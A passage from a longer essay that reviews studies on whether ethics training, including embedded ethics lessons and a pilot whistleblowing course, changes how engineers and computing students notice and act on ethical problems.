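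Attitudes matter mainly because they affect behavior, but there is less evidence on whether ethics lessons change what people do. The simplest intervention, telling people to consider a code of ethics, seems to do very little. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a large professional society for computing, and found no difference between those participants' decisions and those of a control group. This suggests that reminding people of general principles isn't enough, but it doesn't show that teaching fails, because reading a code involves much less than taking a course.

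Elana Goldenkoff and Erin Cech describe more hopeful results in The Conversation. They and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli surveyed more than 500 working engineers from many fields. Engineers who had received ethics and public welfare training in school were 30 per cent more likely than those who had not to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action.

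These figures are relative, so if 20 per cent of untrained engineers had noticed an issue, a 30 per cent increase would mean that 26 per cent of trained engineers had. If the figures are odds ratios, like those from the survey of product managers, the real differences are a little smaller. If the second figure compares all trained engineers with all untrained ones, some of the extra action came from more of the trained engineers having noticed a problem. In that case, trained engineers who had noticed a problem were only about 17 per cent more likely to act on it than untrained engineers who had noticed one (1.52 divided by 1.30).

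The figures appear to come from Cech and Finelli's *Learning to prioritize the public good*, a study of a representative sample of American engineers. Training in engineering classes was associated with noticing and acting on problems, while training elsewhere in college, at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference. Only about a third of the engineers had received such training in their undergraduate engineering programmes, and nearly a third had never received any.

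This survey has the same weakness as the index, since engineers who care about the public may be more likely to choose such classes or remember them. But if memory alone explained the association, we would expect a similar one for workplace training, because concerned engineers would remember that too. The difference between the settings is therefore some evidence that engineering classes have an effect of their own.

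Cech and Finelli's findings are weaker evidence for embedding ethics in technical courses. Vinson, in *Who is responsible for eliminating technology bias?*, takes them to suggest that ethics works best alongside technical material rather than as a stand-alone topic. But the findings compare engineering classes with the rest of college, and a separate ethics course taught by an engineering department could also count as an engineering class, so the comparison doesn't settle which kind is better.

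An earlier, smaller study addresses more directly whether people see ethics as their job. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals’ Reasoning* (2022), Cech and Finelli asked 120 working engineers to imagine designing a phone camera and discovering that their boss was falsifying data. The study randomly varied what the data concerned: toxic materials, whether the camera worked on all skin tones, access for disabled people, or reports of sexual harassment. The engineers then rated statements from 1 to 5, including "This issue is irrelevant to my work in the division".

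The average answer to that question was 2.9 on a five-point scale, just below the midpoint, although the boss was committing fraud. After adjustment for background, engineers who remembered undergraduate training in ethical responsibilities scored about one point lower than those who didn't, which is a large difference. The same training made no significant difference to whether they would feel comfortable reporting the boss. Training on public welfare and on the consequences of technology had a slight association with comfort, but it was too weak to be sure of in such a small sample.

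So training may help people see a problem as theirs without making it much easier to act on. This would fit what Widder and colleagues heard from engineers with ethical concerns, who were already convinced that the problem was their business and mostly needed more power. But the scenario study randomly assigned only which scenario each engineer read, not who had taken ethics classes, and it recruited participants from a website where people do small paid tasks.

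In Cech's latest survey, which Vinson describes, about a third of engineers did not believe that technology could be biased. Those who strongly separated technical work from social and political concerns were less likely to recognise bias or to think that addressing it was part of their job. Cech had earlier blamed belief in this separation for students' declining concern, and here she measured it directly. The link is partly a matter of definition, though, because someone who thinks social questions have no place in engineering is already close to thinking that engineers need not deal with bias.

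In a 2024 study, Horton and colleagues followed students from Toronto's embedded ethics lessons into internships and research jobs. According to the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, the results suggest that the lessons can help students recognise and deal with ethical issues at work, but the researchers want further assessment. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* quotes one intern who added accessibility features at their own expense, though nobody had asked for them. Another recognised that some personal data might have been collected unethically and handled it more carefully. The programme chose these examples, so they may not be typical.

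### Teaching students whom to tell

Goldenkoff and Cech also interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. Most could describe the dangers of AI, but they often said no when asked whether they felt equipped to respond to an unethical situation. One asked the interviewer, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" About a third seemed apathetic about ethics training. Another student thought misuse of a product was not an engineer's concern.

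*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes a short course that tries to teach students whom to go to with a concern, which a lesson on theories of discrimination won't do. For two hours a week over seven weeks, students compared companies' ethics statements with an engineering society's code, discussed what stops engineers from speaking up, and wrote a newspaper opinion piece about a technology that worried them. They also learned about company hotlines, government regulators and legal protection for whistleblowers, and planned how they would report several kinds of wrongdoing.

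Sixteen students took the pilot course in autumn 2024. Afterwards, they worried more about the effects of technology on privacy and security. One student who had thought engineers could do little about public welfare now saw them as responsible for being watchdogs. The idea is promising, but there is almost no evidence for it yet, because the course was optional and had no comparison group. The pilot was also a separate course, although Finelli and Cech plan to eventually move its content into required engineering courses.

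Teaching students how to report a problem would also give them less reason, once they are engineers, to tell themselves that it is somebody else's responsibility. The lessons at Harvard and Northeastern mostly don't do this. In Cech and Finelli's national survey, 17 per cent of engineers had met an ethical concern serious enough to make them think about leaving their job, so many students will eventually need to know how to report one.

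### Does a visiting philosopher make ethics look like someone else's job?

Embedded ethics may reinforce the idea that ethics is someone else's responsibility. If a philosopher talks about fairness while the professor answers emails at the back, students see a computer scientist leaving ethics to a specialist. In its pilot survey, Harvard asked students about "the ethics guest lecture".

Grosz and colleagues worried that students might see the ethics lesson as an optional extra. They therefore wanted professors to help design it, attend and take part, and mention ethical issues at other points in the course. They also wanted the assignment to count towards the grade, "however minor" its share. Toronto goes further by having computer scientists and philosophers design and teach each lesson together, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute says that ethics there is not "an add-on or guest lecture".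 In Toronto's machine-learning course, students learn how recommendation systems work and then discuss whether the systems should give people what they prefer or aim for something else, such as their well-being.

Removing the philosopher would create a different problem. Raji and colleagues worried that computing departments that teach ethics on their own lead students to think they need nobody's help. Joint teaching avoids both problems because students see an engineer who treats ethics as part of her work and also asks someone who knows more about it. The CV engineer should work with her company's ethics team in roughly the same way.

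Northeastern's results suggest that ethics lessons can achieve some aims without the professor's close involvement. Computing staff had little input into some of the lessons, yet students still changed their minds about values in design and about the law. But their agreement with the statement closest to a designer's own responsibility changed no more than their answers to the check question. They already agreed with it so strongly that we can't tell whether more involvement would have helped. The two instructors also held joint posts in philosophy and computer science, so they were not quite visitors.

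Students may reject an ethics lesson even when an engineer teaches it. When Finelli, who has three degrees in electrical engineering, discussed conflict minerals in a circuits class, some students were very interested, but others told her that this wasn't the place for it. Those who objected had evidently learned before her class that ethics belongs elsewhere, and one lesson was not going to change all their minds.

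The criticism is therefore a good reason to change how departments run these lessons, but not to abandon them. The easiest change is probably the one Grosz and colleagues recommend, which is to return to the ethics material later in the course. A machine-learning professor could bring up the hiring case again three weeks later, while explaining false positives, which would take two minutes and wouldn't require the philosopher to be there.
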